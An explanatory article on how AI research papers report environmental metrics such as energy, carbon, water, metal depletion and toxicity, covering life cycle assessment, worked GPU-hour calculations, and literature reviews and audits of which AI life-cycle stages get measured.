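# Which environmental metrics AI research papers report, and which stages of the AI life cycle they leave out

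## The metrics and the stages of the AI life cycle

The environmental footprint of artificial intelligence (AI) includes the electricity, water, metals and land that AI systems use, and the greenhouse gases, toxic substances and scrap they produce. The footprint of a model such as a chatbot comes from the machines that run it, as companies mine metals, make chips from them, build data centres, run the equipment and finally discard it. Papers with figures for these burdens began to appear in some number in 2019, when Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated the energy use and carbon emissions of training language models. The papers rarely count the same things. One reports kilowatt-hours for a single training run, while another reports kilograms of carbon dioxide for a chip from mining to disposal. Comparing them requires knowing what each unit measures and where each count begins and ends.

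### The metrics and their units

Energy, measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh), is the simplest metric. Researchers either read it from a meter or calculate it from running time and power. Many papers start from a proxy metric, a quantity they can use to estimate an environmental burden. The usual proxy is the GPU-hour, which is one hour of running time on one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing. Another is the number of calculations in a training run. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) uses both. One of its methods multiplies a model's training time by the number of GPU cards. The other divides the total calculations by 27% of the card's peak speed, which is the assumed speed of a card in training.

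Greenhouse gas emissions are measured in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e). The European Commission's *Life Cycle Assessment & the EF methods* defines this unit by comparing the warming effect of each gas with that of 1 kg of CO2, and a table from the Commission's Joint Research Centre makes the comparison over 100 years. Operational CO2e comes from running equipment, and researchers calculate it by multiplying electricity use by the carbon intensity of the grid, in kg CO2e per kWh. Embodied CO2e comes from making, transporting and disposing of equipment and buildings, and researchers rely on databases or manufacturers for these figures. For example, NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* reports about 1,312 kg CO2e for a board of eight H100 GPUs, from raw material extraction to final assembly (cradle-to-gate). *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the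 Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) takes its figure of 164 kg per GPU from this summary, but warns that NVIDIA's scope is partial.

Water figures are given in litres or cubic metres. They should cover only consumption, meaning water that evaporates or otherwise does not return to its source, and exclude water that a plant withdraws and returns. Data centres consume water on site for cooling, and the power stations that supply them consume more elsewhere. Water usage effectiveness (WUE), in litres per kWh of computing, measures only the on-site consumption. The Commission's water category weights each cubic metre by local scarcity, so a litre in a dry region counts for more.

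Abiotic depletion measures the use of scarce minerals and metals in kilograms of antimony equivalent (kg Sb eq). Antimony is the reference substance, as CO2 is for warming. No instrument measures abiotic depletion directly, so researchers need a list of what a device contains, and they often have to guess what belongs on it. *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (2026) uses a calculator from the French environment agency ADEME. The paper takes card specifications from a public hardware website, assumes that every casing weighs 150 g, and uses a default setting in which the radiator makes up 53% of the weight.

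Toxicity has two common units, the comparative toxic unit for humans (CTUh) and the one for ecosystems (CTUe). Both come from USEtox, a model of what happens to a chemical after its release. Each score is the sum of the mass of each substance multiplied by a factor for that substance and the place of release (urban air, fresh water, farm soil and so on). The CTUh measures cases of disease. The Technical University of Denmark's slides *USEtox characterizing ecotoxicological impacts of chemicals in LCA* give benzene in urban air a factor of 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ cases per kilogram, or about one case for every 1,800 tonnes. The CTUe combines the fraction of species that the chemical may affect with the volume of water and the length of time.

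*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a data centre's electricity use drives both carbon emissions and water consumption, while its hardware has embodied carbon and ends up as electronic waste. Someone who knows the energy use of a training run can therefore estimate its carbon emissions and water consumption with one conversion factor for each, but estimating its use of metals requires studying the equipment separately.

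### Life cycle assessment

Life cycle assessment (LCA) is the standard method for adding up all these burdens from raw materials to disposal. The international standards body ISO (2006) set out its principles in ISO 14040, which it reviewed and confirmed in 2022. The standard divides an assessment into four phases, and its full text is reproduced in the Bahamas Bureau of Standards and Quality's *Environmental management* (2023). For example, *More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025) applies all four phases to NVIDIA's A100 GPU.

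The first phase is setting the goal and scope, including the functional unit (what the study assigns the burden to) and the system boundary (which processes it counts and which it leaves out). One functional unit Falk and colleagues chose was the complete training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, which took 1,080,000 GPU-hours in France. The second phase is the inventory, a list of every input and output inside the boundary. For this the researchers took a card apart, ground up its components, dissolved them in acid and analysed the metals, and they assumed a power draw of 400 watts for the use phase. The third phase, impact assessment, centres on characterisation, which means multiplying each inventory entry by a factor that converts it into the unit of a category, as in the benzene example. Falk and colleagues did this for 16 categories. The last phase, interpretation,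 involves checking the results against the goal and testing how far they depend on assumptions.

According to the ISO text, an LCA yields potential impacts relative to the functional unit and does not predict actual damage. There is also no scientific basis for reducing the impact categories to one overall score, because someone would have to decide how much a case of disease weighs against a tonne of CO2e.

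The choice of functional unit can determine the result before anyone has collected data. In ISO's example, comparing paper towels with an electric hand dryer requires counting per pair of hands dried, not per towel or per machine. AI has no agreed unit. Strubell and colleagues counted per trained model. *Sustainability and Computing* assesses the image generator Stable Diffusion as an end-to-end service. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced "compute carbon intensity", which relates the emissions of Google's AI chips to the amount of computation. A more efficient chip improves this measure even if its owner uses it to train a larger model with a larger footprint.

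Hardware outlasts any one training run, so a study has to divide the environmental burden of making it among its uses. Falk and colleagues divided it by time. They assumed that a GPU card works for three years without idling, or 26,280 hours, then divided the card's burden by those hours and multiplied the result by the GPU-hours of the run. By this method, training BLOOM used up the equivalent of about 41 cards. If they had assumed that the cards were idle half the time, BLOOM's share of the manufacturing burden would have doubled.

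The stages a study includes matter at least as much. In the same study's results for GPT-4, electricity used to run the hardware accounted for 96% of the climate impact, while manufacturing accounted for 94% of the human toxicity. A study that covered only the running of the hardware would include nearly all of the climate impact but miss nearly all of the human toxicity.

A study can cover every stage of the life cycle but only one type of environmental impact. Schneider and colleagues assessed Google's chips from cradle to grave (mining to disposal) but counted only greenhouse gases. Clemm, Wimalawarne and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Green AI*, class this kind of carbon footprint as a subset of LCA with a single impact category. An LCA with several categories is a multi-impact assessment. Ligozat, Bugeau and colleagues (2021), in *Unraveling the Hidden Environmental Impacts of AI Solutions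 for Environment*, drew a grid with the stages of the equipment's life along one side and the types of impact along the other. They found that most work on AI up to then had covered only part of one cell, the global warming caused by using the equipment.

### The eight stages

*From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a literature review by Lambert and Luccioni, gives the most detailed breakdown of the AI life cycle, dividing it into eight stages.

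| Stage | What belongs to it | Main burden |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware manufacturing | Mining, chip fabrication, server assembly | Metal depletion, embodied CO2e, water |
| Infrastructure construction | Data centres, networks, cooling and backup systems | Embodied CO2e of cement and steel, land |
| Dataset creation | Web crawling, storage, filtering, synthetic data | Electricity for processing and storage |
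| Experimentation | Trial runs, tuning of settings, comparison of designs | Electricity |
| Training | The final run on the full dataset | Electricity, with its CO2e and water |
| Post-training adaptation | Fine-tuning, distillation into smaller models, quantisation | Electricity, again for each adapted version |
| Deployment and inference | Answering users' requests | Electricity and cooling water, in proportion to use |
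| End of life | Reuse, recycling and disposal of equipment | Electronic waste and toxic materials |

The order of the stages is for convenience, as Lambert and Luccioni acknowledge, because developers go back and forth between them. The scheme also combines two life cycles that Clemm and colleagues keep separate. Manufacturing, construction and end of life are stages in the life cycle of equipment, and the other five are stages of work with the software that runs on it. Part of the environmental burden of making a GPU therefore belongs to every dataset, experiment and answer it processes.

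This overlap makes the term "use" confusing. LCA specialists count training as part of a GPU's "use phase" because the card is in use, but to an AI developer "use" suggests inference, the running of a finished model. Ligozat and colleagues added a note about this and called inference the "application phase" instead.

The term "life cycle" is also used inconsistently. It has settled boundaries in sustainability research, but *From Cradle to Cloud* found that some AI papers apply it only to training and inference, while others include data collection, buildings and hardware. A study with "life cycle" in its title therefore may not cover mining or disposal.

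### From GPU-hours to kilograms of carbon

Most energy and carbon figures for training come from two short formulas:

energy (kWh) = GPU-hours × average power per GPU (kW) × (1 + host overhead) × PUE

carbon (kg CO2e) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity (kg CO2e per kWh)

Host overhead is the power drawn by the processors, memory and networking around the GPU. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.5, cooling and other services add 50% to the computing equipment's electricity use.

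Thomassen (2026), in *Mapping the Schedule × Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training*, applied both formulas in an appendix. The paper is not about the environment. It asks how best to train small language models whose weights take up only a few bits each, and it rests on 1,345 training runs on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona. The runs and their preparation took 2,020 hours on H100 GPUs:

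2,020 × 0.600 × 1.30 × 1.08 = about 1,702 kWh

Spain's grid emitted an average of 132 g CO2e per kWh in 2025, which puts the emissions at about 225 kg CO2e. This figure is location-based, meaning that it uses the local grid's average. A market-based figure would use the emissions of the electricity the operator buys by contract. Thomassen could not find the supercomputer's contracts, but calculated that a fully renewable supply would reduce the total to between 17 and 84 kg. The appendix gives water use as roughly 3,060 litres, based on a generic European value of 1.8 litres per kWh.

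The appendix is more open than most and lists every assumption, so readers can test its estimate. Only the GPU-hours come from a log, kept by the supercomputer's job scheduler, and the parts that the paper itemises add up to about 1,910 hours, some 5% short of the total. The 600 watts is a judgement about how hard the chips worked. At their rated maximum of 700 watts, the energy would be 1,985 kWh. The 30% overhead comes from earlier literature, and the PUE of 1.08 is a design target for the supercomputer. Lambert and Luccioni report that papers commonly assume a PUE of 1.5 to 1.8. At 600 watts and a PUE of 1.5, the estimate for the same runs would be 2,363 kWh.

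The carbon intensity of electricity can matter more than any of these. Thomassen notes that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 755 times as much energy as the Barcelona runs but caused about 2,450 times the emissions, because its electricity was much more carbon-intensive. With the same electricity as GPT-3, the Barcelona runs would have emitted about 730 kg.

The water figure needs the most care. It covers water used at power stations but omits cooling at the supercomputer, for which no WUE was available. The Lucie 7B assessment counted only on-site cooling, so the two papers' "water" figures do not overlap.

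Beyond on-site water, the appendix contains nothing on the manufacture of the GPUs and servers, the building, the metals, toxic releases or disposal. The missing carbon can be roughly estimated for the GPUs. Spread over three years of continuous use, NVIDIA's figure of 164 kg per H100 comes to about 6 g per hour, or about 13 kg for the whole project. That is 6% of the location-based total, though it would be at least 15% of the market-based one, and it excludes the rest of the server. The omission is therefore tolerable for carbon on an ordinary grid. Metals and toxicity can't be estimated this way because the appendix gives no figure to correct, and manufacturing tends to account for the larger part of these impacts.

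### Mentioning, estimating and measuring

Saying that a paper "covers" a burden is ambiguous, because the paper may mention it, estimate it or measure it. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* mentions water use and toxicity in a footnote as important impacts of computing hardware, but its calculations are for carbon and metals. The Lucie assessment names fine particles and ionising radiation as marginal. A keyword search would find all four burdens, although neither paper gives numbers for them.

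Thomassen's 1,702 kWh and the antimony equivalents from the ADEME calculator are both estimates. The antimony figures have weaker support because they depend on assumed weights, while Thomassen's energy figure is based on logged hours. Measuring the energy would have required the software on MareNostrum 5 that records each job's consumption. In the appendix, Thomassen recommends this software for future work and explains that modelling was the best option left for runs that had already finished.

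Counts of the literature do not always distinguish between measuring, estimating and discussing a stage's impact. When Lambert and Luccioni assigned papers to stages, they disregarded brief mentions but counted any stage that a paper had measured, estimated or discussed in methodological detail. Their tally may therefore include stages for which a paper gave no number.

Researchers can also measure some burdens more directly than others. A meter can record electricity and cooling water, but calculating carbon emissions from the electricity reading requires an emission factor for the grid. A laboratory can analyse the metals in a card, as Falk and colleagues did, but converting those results to antimony equivalents or cases of disease always requires a model.

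## Literature reviews that count metrics and stages

*From Cradle to Cloud* contains the most detailed count of which life-cycle stages research covers. Lambert and Luccioni published it at the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. They began with 82 records and kept 61 works from 2019 to 2025, including journal articles, conference papers, preprints and company reports. They assigned each work to every stage it covered, so a paper on training and inference counts toward both.

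| Stage | Works | Share of 61 | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware manufacturing | 20 | 33% | Manufacturing, or any other part of the hardware's life cycle |
| Infrastructure construction | 25 | 41% | Mostly an overhead added to computing electricity |
| Dataset creation | 5 | 8% | Gathering, generating or preprocessing data |
| Experimentation | 8 | 13% | Trial runs treated separately from the final run |
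| Training | 31 | 51% | Energy or emissions of training runs |
| Post-training adaptation | 0 | 0% | Only adaptation modelled as a stage of its own |
| Deployment and inference | 36 | 59% | Impacts of running a finished model |
| End of life | 8 | 13% | Disposal, recycling or recovery of materials |

The eight counts add up to 133, or just over two stages per work, so the percentages total far more than 100. An appendix lists the stages for all 61 works, and a recount from it matches every total in the table to within one work. Twenty-five works cover a single stage, and 13 of those cover only inference. One work has no stage but is still included in the denominator. Judging by its title, it is about using machine learning to carry out life cycle assessments.

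### What the labels include

The share for infrastructure construction is surprisingly high, given that this stage involves cement, steel and land, and most of the 25 works don't address any of these. Lambert and Luccioni explain that the papers usually cover infrastructure indirectly, through a facility overhead such as PUE. The appendix labels the stage "Data Center (construction, cooling, etc.)", which is broad enough to include such overheads.

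Carbontracker, a tool that logs the energy use of training runs, is among the 25. Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, report that it multiplies energy by a default PUE of 1.58 and leaves out embodied emissions. It is therefore counted only because it includes the electricity for cooling and power supply. According to *From Cradle to Cloud*, only a few works assign any of the burden of constructing data centres to AI. It doesn't give a number, but the share of works that include construction must be far below 41%.

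The hardware count has a similar problem. Ten works in the appendix have the label "Hardware Manufacturing", and one on water has "Supply-chain manufacturing". The others in the count have only "Hardware (GPU/CPU life cycle)". Some of these cover manufacturing, such as the paper on EcoLogits, a tool that estimates the footprint of individual requests to a chatbot. Others probably do not, such as one on capping the power of GPUs in a supercomputing centre and another comparing the performance and energy efficiency of successive GPU generations. The share of works that deal with manufacturing is therefore between 18% and 33%.

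The smaller counts include works that discuss a stage without measuring it separately. Two of the five works on datasets are conceptual frameworks, by Ligozat and colleagues and by Christiane Plociennik and colleagues, which argue that data work belongs inside the system boundary. Eight works treat experimentation as a stage, but only a few estimate its energy or emissions separately. Lambert and Luccioni write that the eight works on end of life "mention" disposal or recycling, a weaker description than "explicitly model", which they use for datasets.

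Training is better covered, since most of the 31 works give a figure for it, but the figures are often incomplete. Lambert and Luccioni found that many papers leave out failed runs and debugging, and many give only the running time and hardware type. Some report "GPU hours" without specifying whether the figure is for one GPU or a whole cluster.

Assigning works to stages also takes judgement, and some choices are odd. The appendix lists *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, a 2022 paper by David Patterson and colleagues at Google, under inference alone, although Lambert and Luccioni cite it twice in their discussion of training. In a sample of 61 works, each such decision changes a stage's percentage by 1.6 points.

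### The zero for post-training adaptation

The zero for adaptation is striking because fine-tuning and similar methods are now a routine part of AI development. It is partly due to the coding rule, since Lambert and Luccioni counted only works that model adaptation as a separate stage. They add that a small handful of papers mention it in passing or fold it into "training". A paper whose training figure included fine-tuning would therefore have counted under training. The appendix has a label for every stage except post-training.

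Another review, by Rojahn and Grum (2025) in *Green AI*, used a different rule and got a different answer. It checked 43 articles against 33 "subphases" of the AI life cycle, including fine-tuning. It counted an article as covering a subphase if the article gave a concrete method, a quantity with a unit or a working procedure for it, but not if the article only mentioned it. Several articles met this standard for fine-tuning.

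One of them is a 2021 paper by Patterson and colleagues on the emissions of training large neural networks. It is also among the 61 works in *From Cradle to Cloud*, which labels it only with training and data centres. Rojahn and Grum gave it ten ticks, including manufacturing and inference. The two reviews differ so much on what counts as covering a stage that a count of zero under one review's criteria can be positive under the other's.

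The zero also depends on the choice of works. Kim and colleagues describe a 2024 study that calculated carbon footprints for fine-tuning an image model on medical scans, but that study is not among the 61 works. The zero is good evidence that authors rarely report adaptation separately from training, but not that nobody has measured it.

### A second count of stages

Rojahn and Grum also summarised their grid by phase. They grouped the 33 subphases into five phases and calculated what share of each phase's subphases the average article covered:

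| Phase | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Running the model | 39.5% |
| Hardware and infrastructure | 36.7% |
| Development, including training | 24.0% |
| Maintenance | 22.1% |
| End of life | 17.1% |

Each figure is the average share of a phase's subphases ticked for an article, so the figures cannot be compared directly with the table from *From Cradle to Cloud*, which gives shares of articles. The hardware phase has five subphases, so 36.7% means that the average article had ticks for just under two. The figure for development is low partly because that phase has 13 subphases, including goal-setting and documentation, and a paper that thoroughly measured the energy of training might have ticks for only one or two.

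Researchers may still neglect hardware despite its second place, because the ticks seem to overstate what the articles cover. For example, the 2019 paper in which Alexandre Lacoste and colleagues introduced ML CO2 Impact, an online calculator for training emissions, has ticks for "low-impact manufacturing" and "green logistics". Kim and colleagues list this calculator among the tools that do not count embodied emissions.

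Vocabulary may be part of the explanation. Rojahn and Grum built the grid from terms they extracted from the articles, and one of the most common, "production", occurred in 32 of the 43. The word can mean manufacturing, but software developers also use it for a live service. When Rojahn and Grum sorted their full sample of 103 articles by theme, only 13 (12.6%) fell under hardware and infrastructure, which included techniques for reducing the power chips use while running.

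End of life came last at 17.1%, and even that figure overstates the attention to scrapped equipment, because three of the phase's six subphases are about reusing, archiving and deleting models. An article on reusing a trained model could raise the average without mentioning electronic waste. A simpler comparison is that 35 of the 43 articles used the term "inference", while 11 used "disposal".

### Energy, carbon and water

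The reviews' findings are more consistent on metrics than on stages. Lambert and Luccioni found that most works report electricity use and convert it to CO2e, while fewer than 20% (at most 12 of the 61) report water. Only four of the 61 titles refer to water, three of them from 2025. Lambert and Luccioni call reporting water use per query for AI services "virtually unheard of". Toxicity and metal depletion are also rarely reported.

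They also cross-tabulated metrics with stages. A paper that reports energy for both training and inference belongs in two cells of that table, so adding up the cells in a row counts the paper twice. Finding the number of papers that report a metric requires a separate count.

A much larger review gives a lower figure for water. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026), in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, selected 1,291 studies from 6,655 records, and 523 of those studies deal with the environment. Studies of energy use and CO2 emissions together make up 72% of the 523. Studies of water make up less than 5%, and studies of materials, land and biodiversity are even rarer.

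The two samples contain different kinds of research, so comparing them doesn't show that water is four times as rare as Lambert and Luccioni found. Of the 523 studies, 58% are about the effects of using AI, such as to run a power grid or make a factory more efficient. Another 11% are about wider effects on the economy and on behaviour. The remaining 31% or so, some 162 studies, cover the impacts of computing itself, which is the subject of nearly all the works in *From Cradle to Cloud*. In a study of smart grids, "energy" can mean the electricity that AI saves. This also helps explain why Luna Carmeno and colleagues classed 82% of the environmental studies as positive about AI's impact.

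A rough calculation narrows the gap between the two reviews' figures. Less than 5% of 523 studies is at most 26. If all 26 were about computing, they would make up 16% of the 162 computing studies, which is consistent with "fewer than 20%". The real share is probably lower, because some of the water studies may be about uses of AI, such as irrigation.

According to the review's supplement, the chart behind the 72% counts pairs of a study and an impact, so a study of both energy and CO2 counts twice. If 100 studies all consider energy and 40 of them also consider water, there are 140 pairs, and energy has a share of 71% even though every study covers it. If Luna Carmeno and colleagues calculated their percentages this way, the share of studies that consider energy or carbon could be higher than 72%, and the share that consider water could be higher than 5%. But the text of the article describes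 the 72% as a share of the sample, so it is unclear which calculation they used.

An older review, *A Systematic Review of Green AI* (Verdecchia, Sallou and Cruz, 2023), examined 98 studies in Green AI, the field concerned with reducing AI's footprint. Of these, 81 dealt with energy efficiency, 20 with carbon and nine with a broader ecological footprint, with some overlap. Only a fifth of the studies covered carbon, which Lambert and Luccioni treat as a standard metric alongside energy. The change is smaller than it looks, since carbon emissions can be calculated from energy use with a single conversion factor.

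Most measurement tools also estimate the impact of running hardware but not of making it. Kim and colleagues compared 14 tools for estimating AI's energy use or emissions and found that only two, LLMCarbon and EcoLogits, count the embodied emissions of hardware. EcoLogits also estimates abiotic depletion.

### From training to inference

Verdecchia and colleagues searched the literature in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Half of the studies they reviewed were about training, only 17% were about inference, and the remaining third considered the whole process or no particular phase. These three groups do not overlap, unlike the stage counts in *From Cradle to Cloud*. Regrouping the 61 works using the appendix makes the two reviews comparable.

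| Coverage | Verdecchia and colleagues, 98 studies to July 2022 | *From Cradle to Cloud*, 61 works from 2019 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training but not inference | 49 (50%) | 13 (21%) |
| Inference but not training | 17 (17%) | 18 (30%) |
| Both | 32 (33%) | 19 (31%) |
| Neither | 0 | 11 (18%) |

In the older review, studies of training alone outnumbered studies of inference alone by almost three to one, but in the newer review they are in the minority. The share of studies that cover both has hardly changed.

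However, the samples differ in content as well as date. Verdecchia and colleagues accepted only studies about software, so none of theirs falls under "neither". Their sample also comes from an earlier period of AI. Images were the most common type of data, 24 of the studies concerned small devices at the edge of a network, and only one study was identified as focusing on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Part of the shift is therefore a change in the kind of AI that people study.

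The dates of the 61 works offer a check within a single sample:

| Year of work | Works | Cover training | Cover inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 2023 and 2024 | 22 | 10 | 12 |
| 2025 | 29 | 14 | 20 |

The numbers are small, especially in the first row, but they show the same trend. Works on inference began to outnumber works on training in about 2023, and the gap has since grown. This trend is better evidence for the shift than the totals are, because inference leads by only five works overall, and moving the misfiled Patterson paper from inference to training would reduce that lead to three.

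Other recent reviews still describe inference as neglected. Kim and colleagues, who covered publications up to the end of October 2025, write that most studies concentrate on training and that inference is "comparatively understudied", but they do not give a count to support this. Luna Carmeno and colleagues also list inference among the neglected phases. They ended their database searches in December 2024, so they missed most of the work from 2025, when the number of inference studies grew fastest.

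The complaint is still partly true, because although papers on inference have become common, most of them do not measure the services people use. Kim and colleagues point out that academics mostly measure inference on local GPUs, whereas most people use commercial cloud services. Lambert and Luccioni likewise found that most inference studies take place under controlled conditions or are one-off cases, and that very few industrial reports cover a live service with its idle machines, cooling and water.

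The tools have been slower to change. Of the 14 that Kim and colleagues compare, seven have training as their only stated target, two have only inference, and three have both. The other two can measure any Python program. In practice, several of the training tools also work for inference, so the stated targets reflect what the developers had in mind more than a technical barrier.

### How the samples shape the results

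The reviews chose their material in very different ways.

| Review | Period | Sample | Eligible work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdecchia and colleagues | To July 2022 | 98 | Scientific papers on the sustainability of AI software |
| Luna Carmeno and colleagues | 2010 to 2024, plus later work found through citations | 523 on the environment | Studies of AI's environmental costs and benefits |
| Rojahn and Grum | 2014 to August 2025 | 103, with 43 in the grid | AI studies with impact figures, life-cycle boundaries or measurement methods |
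| Kim and colleagues | To October 2025 | Not stated | Studies, reports and tools on AI's carbon footprint |
| *From Cradle to Cloud* | 2019 to 2025 | 61 | Papers and reports on AI's environmental footprint |

Kim and colleagues say that they did not select their material systematically and do not claim that it is complete. The review offers a useful comparison of tools, but its general statements about what "most studies" do are informed opinions.

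*From Cradle to Cloud* has a proper count, but its sample is small. Database searches on AI and the environment usually return far more than its 82 records; Rojahn and Grum started with 1,695. This suggests that Lambert and Luccioni did much of their selecting before the formal screening, and that the result depends on which works they knew and considered important. Luccioni co-wrote seven of the 61 works, which is unsurprising for a prominent researcher in the field, but a different team would have assembled a different list. Small differences in the stage counts, such as eight works on experimentation against five on datasets, therefore mean very little. But the gap between 36 works on inference and eight on end of life is too wide for the choice of works to explain.

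The sample also includes works only loosely related to the subject. One is a life cycle assessment of a cooling device for data centres, and another estimates the cost of training AI models, mainly in dollars. A third is a post about server manufacturing on the blog of Boavizta, a group that publishes methods for assessing digital equipment. The post counts towards the shares for hardware, infrastructure and end of life. Dropping it would lower the end-of-life share only from 13% to 12%. Rojahn and Grum excluded grey literature such as blogs and white papers, yet ten of their 93 items from 2019 to 2025 are web resources.

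Search terms are a more serious concern, especially for water. Luna Carmeno and colleagues searched for words such as "environment", "sustainability", "biodiversity", "carbon", "climate change", "energy" and "resource", but not for "water", "land", "minerals" or "waste". In Scopus, one of their three databases, one of the search words also had to appear near a term for AI. The phrase "water footprint of AI" alone would not have been enough for a paper to appear in the results.

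Rojahn and Grum searched for emissions, carbon, power, energy and efficiency. They looked for water only later, when they followed citations, and that step added seven of their 103 articles. Their search terms also included "industry", "manufacturing" and "production", which may have increased coverage of hardware.

The figures for water are therefore low partly because the searches targeted other topics. The search terms are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since many papers on water use probably also contain a word such as "environmental" where a search would find it, and Luna Carmeno and colleagues also followed citations. But the exact percentages for water, land and metals deserve little weight.

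In the older review, Verdecchia and colleagues excluded studies specific to hardware on the grounds that most researchers lack access to specialised equipment. This is why their results don't cover manufacturing and disposal.

The reviews also differ in how carefully people checked the coding. Rojahn and Grum had two assessors screen each record. Verdecchia and colleagues divided the first 190 candidates among three people and discussed the doubtful ones each week. In the largest review, Luna Carmeno did the screening and data extraction alone, but used a language model to extract data from the least relevant studies, about 30% of the sample. She then checked every item the model extracted against the original.

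These reviews do not check the figures in the papers they cover. Verdecchia and colleagues, for example, repeat a reported energy saving of 115%, though a method cannot save more energy than the original method used.

At least eight works, including the papers on ML CO2 Impact and Carbontracker, appear both in the grid by Rojahn and Grum and in *From Cradle to Cloud*. Both reviews find little on end of life, but their agreement rests partly on the same papers.

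## Audits of ordinary AI papers and conference reporting forms

The reviews above cover papers about AI's footprint. Most AI papers are about something else, such as machine translation or robot navigation. Several research teams have checked what these ordinary papers report. About half name the hardware, fewer say how long it ran, and very few give figures for energy or carbon. None of the teams looked for figures on water, metals or toxicity.

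### Early audits of energy and carbon

In *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints of Machine Learning* (2020), which introduced a tool for tracking the energy use of experiments, Peter Henderson and colleagues audited 100 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2019, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 100 papers, 46 named the hardware and 45 gave some kind of running time, but only one measured energy and none reported carbon emissions.

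In *Towards Climate Awareness in NLP Research*, Hershcovich, Bingler and colleagues (2022) collected natural language processing (NLP) papers published from 2016 to 2022 at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and related venues. They used a program to search the deep learning papers for text on five topics: public model weights, training time, energy use, the location of the computing, and emissions. One match was enough to count a paper as mentioning a topic. The shares of papers mentioning energy use and emissions grew over the period but stayed low.

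The team also read 100 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2021, another large NLP conference. Of these, 28 gave a duration and three gave a location. None reported energy or emissions, even though the readers gave borderline cases the benefit of the doubt. The true share could still be as high as about 3%, given the sample size, and Hershcovich and colleagues did find exceptions elsewhere, including an assessment of an Arabic language model that covered data storage and the researchers' travel.

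The durations reported in the 28 papers are of limited use for estimating a whole project's energy use. Many authors gave running times only for specific steps, to help others reproduce the work. A paper might give the time for one training run but not the number of runs.

### Hardware in NLP papers

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined a much larger sample of 13,921 papers from the main programmes of ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, a third NLP conference, between 2020 and 2025. They needed to know which GPUs each paper used because they were testing whether papers that use more GPUs receive more citations. They found that such papers receive only slightly more.

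A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, extracted the model and number of GPUs from the text. "8 A100 GPUs" counted as a full report, "A100 GPUs" as a model without a number, and "GPU servers" as neither. Hardware mentioned only in descriptions of other people's work did not count.

By these rules, 49.6% of the papers named a GPU model, and 38.5% gave both the model and the number of GPUs. The share naming a model rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the share giving both rose from about 15% to 49%.

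The team checked the language model's extraction against 400 hand-coded papers. Two annotators independently coded 120 of these and agreed on the GPU model in 91% of cases and on the number of GPUs in 88%. The language model scored 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1 for getting both right. Most of the 400 were EMNLP 2025 papers whose authors had stated in a checklist that they reported computing details, so the language model's accuracy is less certain on older papers or on papers with nothing to extract.

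The model and number of GPUs don't show how long they were used. To see whether they could estimate actual use, Chen and colleagues read the relevant passages of 240 papers that reported GPUs, 15 from each conference in each year. Only 92 (38.3%) gave any indication of consumption, such as a duration, a number of runs or a count of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). These details were too varied to combine. For example, hours without the number of runs, or runs without hours, can't be converted to GPU-hours without guesswork. The team therefore gave up on measuring consumption.

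If the 38.3% held for all papers that name a GPU model, about 19% of the whole sample would contain such a clue. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the coders looked only at the passages about GPUs and would have missed a running time given elsewhere.

| Audit | Sample | Hardware | Running time | Energy | Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues | 100 NeurIPS papers, 2019 | 46% | 45% | 1% | 0% |
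| Hershcovich and colleagues | 100 EMNLP papers, 2021 | Not coded | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Chen and colleagues, full count | 13,921 NLP papers, 2020 to 2025 | 50% | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |
| Chen and colleagues, manual audit | 240 NLP papers reporting GPUs | All | 38%, including runs or tokens | Not coded separately | Not coded separately |

The lower figures for running time in the later rows are not evidence of a decline, because the fields and coding rules differ.

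*ReuScope* (October 2026), a paper on data reuse in a medical imaging competition, has a careful appendix on computing, but a reader can't calculate total GPU-hours from it. The appendix lists elapsed hours, and the main runs each used one A100. For some additional runs, the records give the GPU model but not the number of cards, and for another group they give neither. The appendix also mentions preliminary and failed runs with incomplete records.

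By contrast, *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) takes its figures from the computing cluster's usage records and includes pilot runs. The project used 279.6 GPU-hours on A6000 cards and about 37 on four other types. An A6000 draws at most 300 watts, so those cards used at most 84 kWh, excluding the rest of the server and cooling. The study's three central repeated training runs account for only 44.8 of the A6000 hours, or 16%, so an estimate based on them alone would have missed most of the energy.

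### Sustainability in robotics papers

The largest audit, *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026), examines whether papers discuss sustainability rather than which environmental metrics they report. It covers nearly 50,000 open-access robotics papers from 2015 to early 2026. It used DeepSeek-V3 to check the full text of each paper for whether it mentioned sustainability, ecological impact, social impact or the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, and whether sustainability was an explicit motive for the research.

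About 6% of the papers mentioned social impact, while sustainability and ecological impact each appeared in fewer than 1.5%. Only 33 papers mentioned the UN goals. Fewer than 5% had an explicit sustainability motive, and the shares barely changed over the decade.

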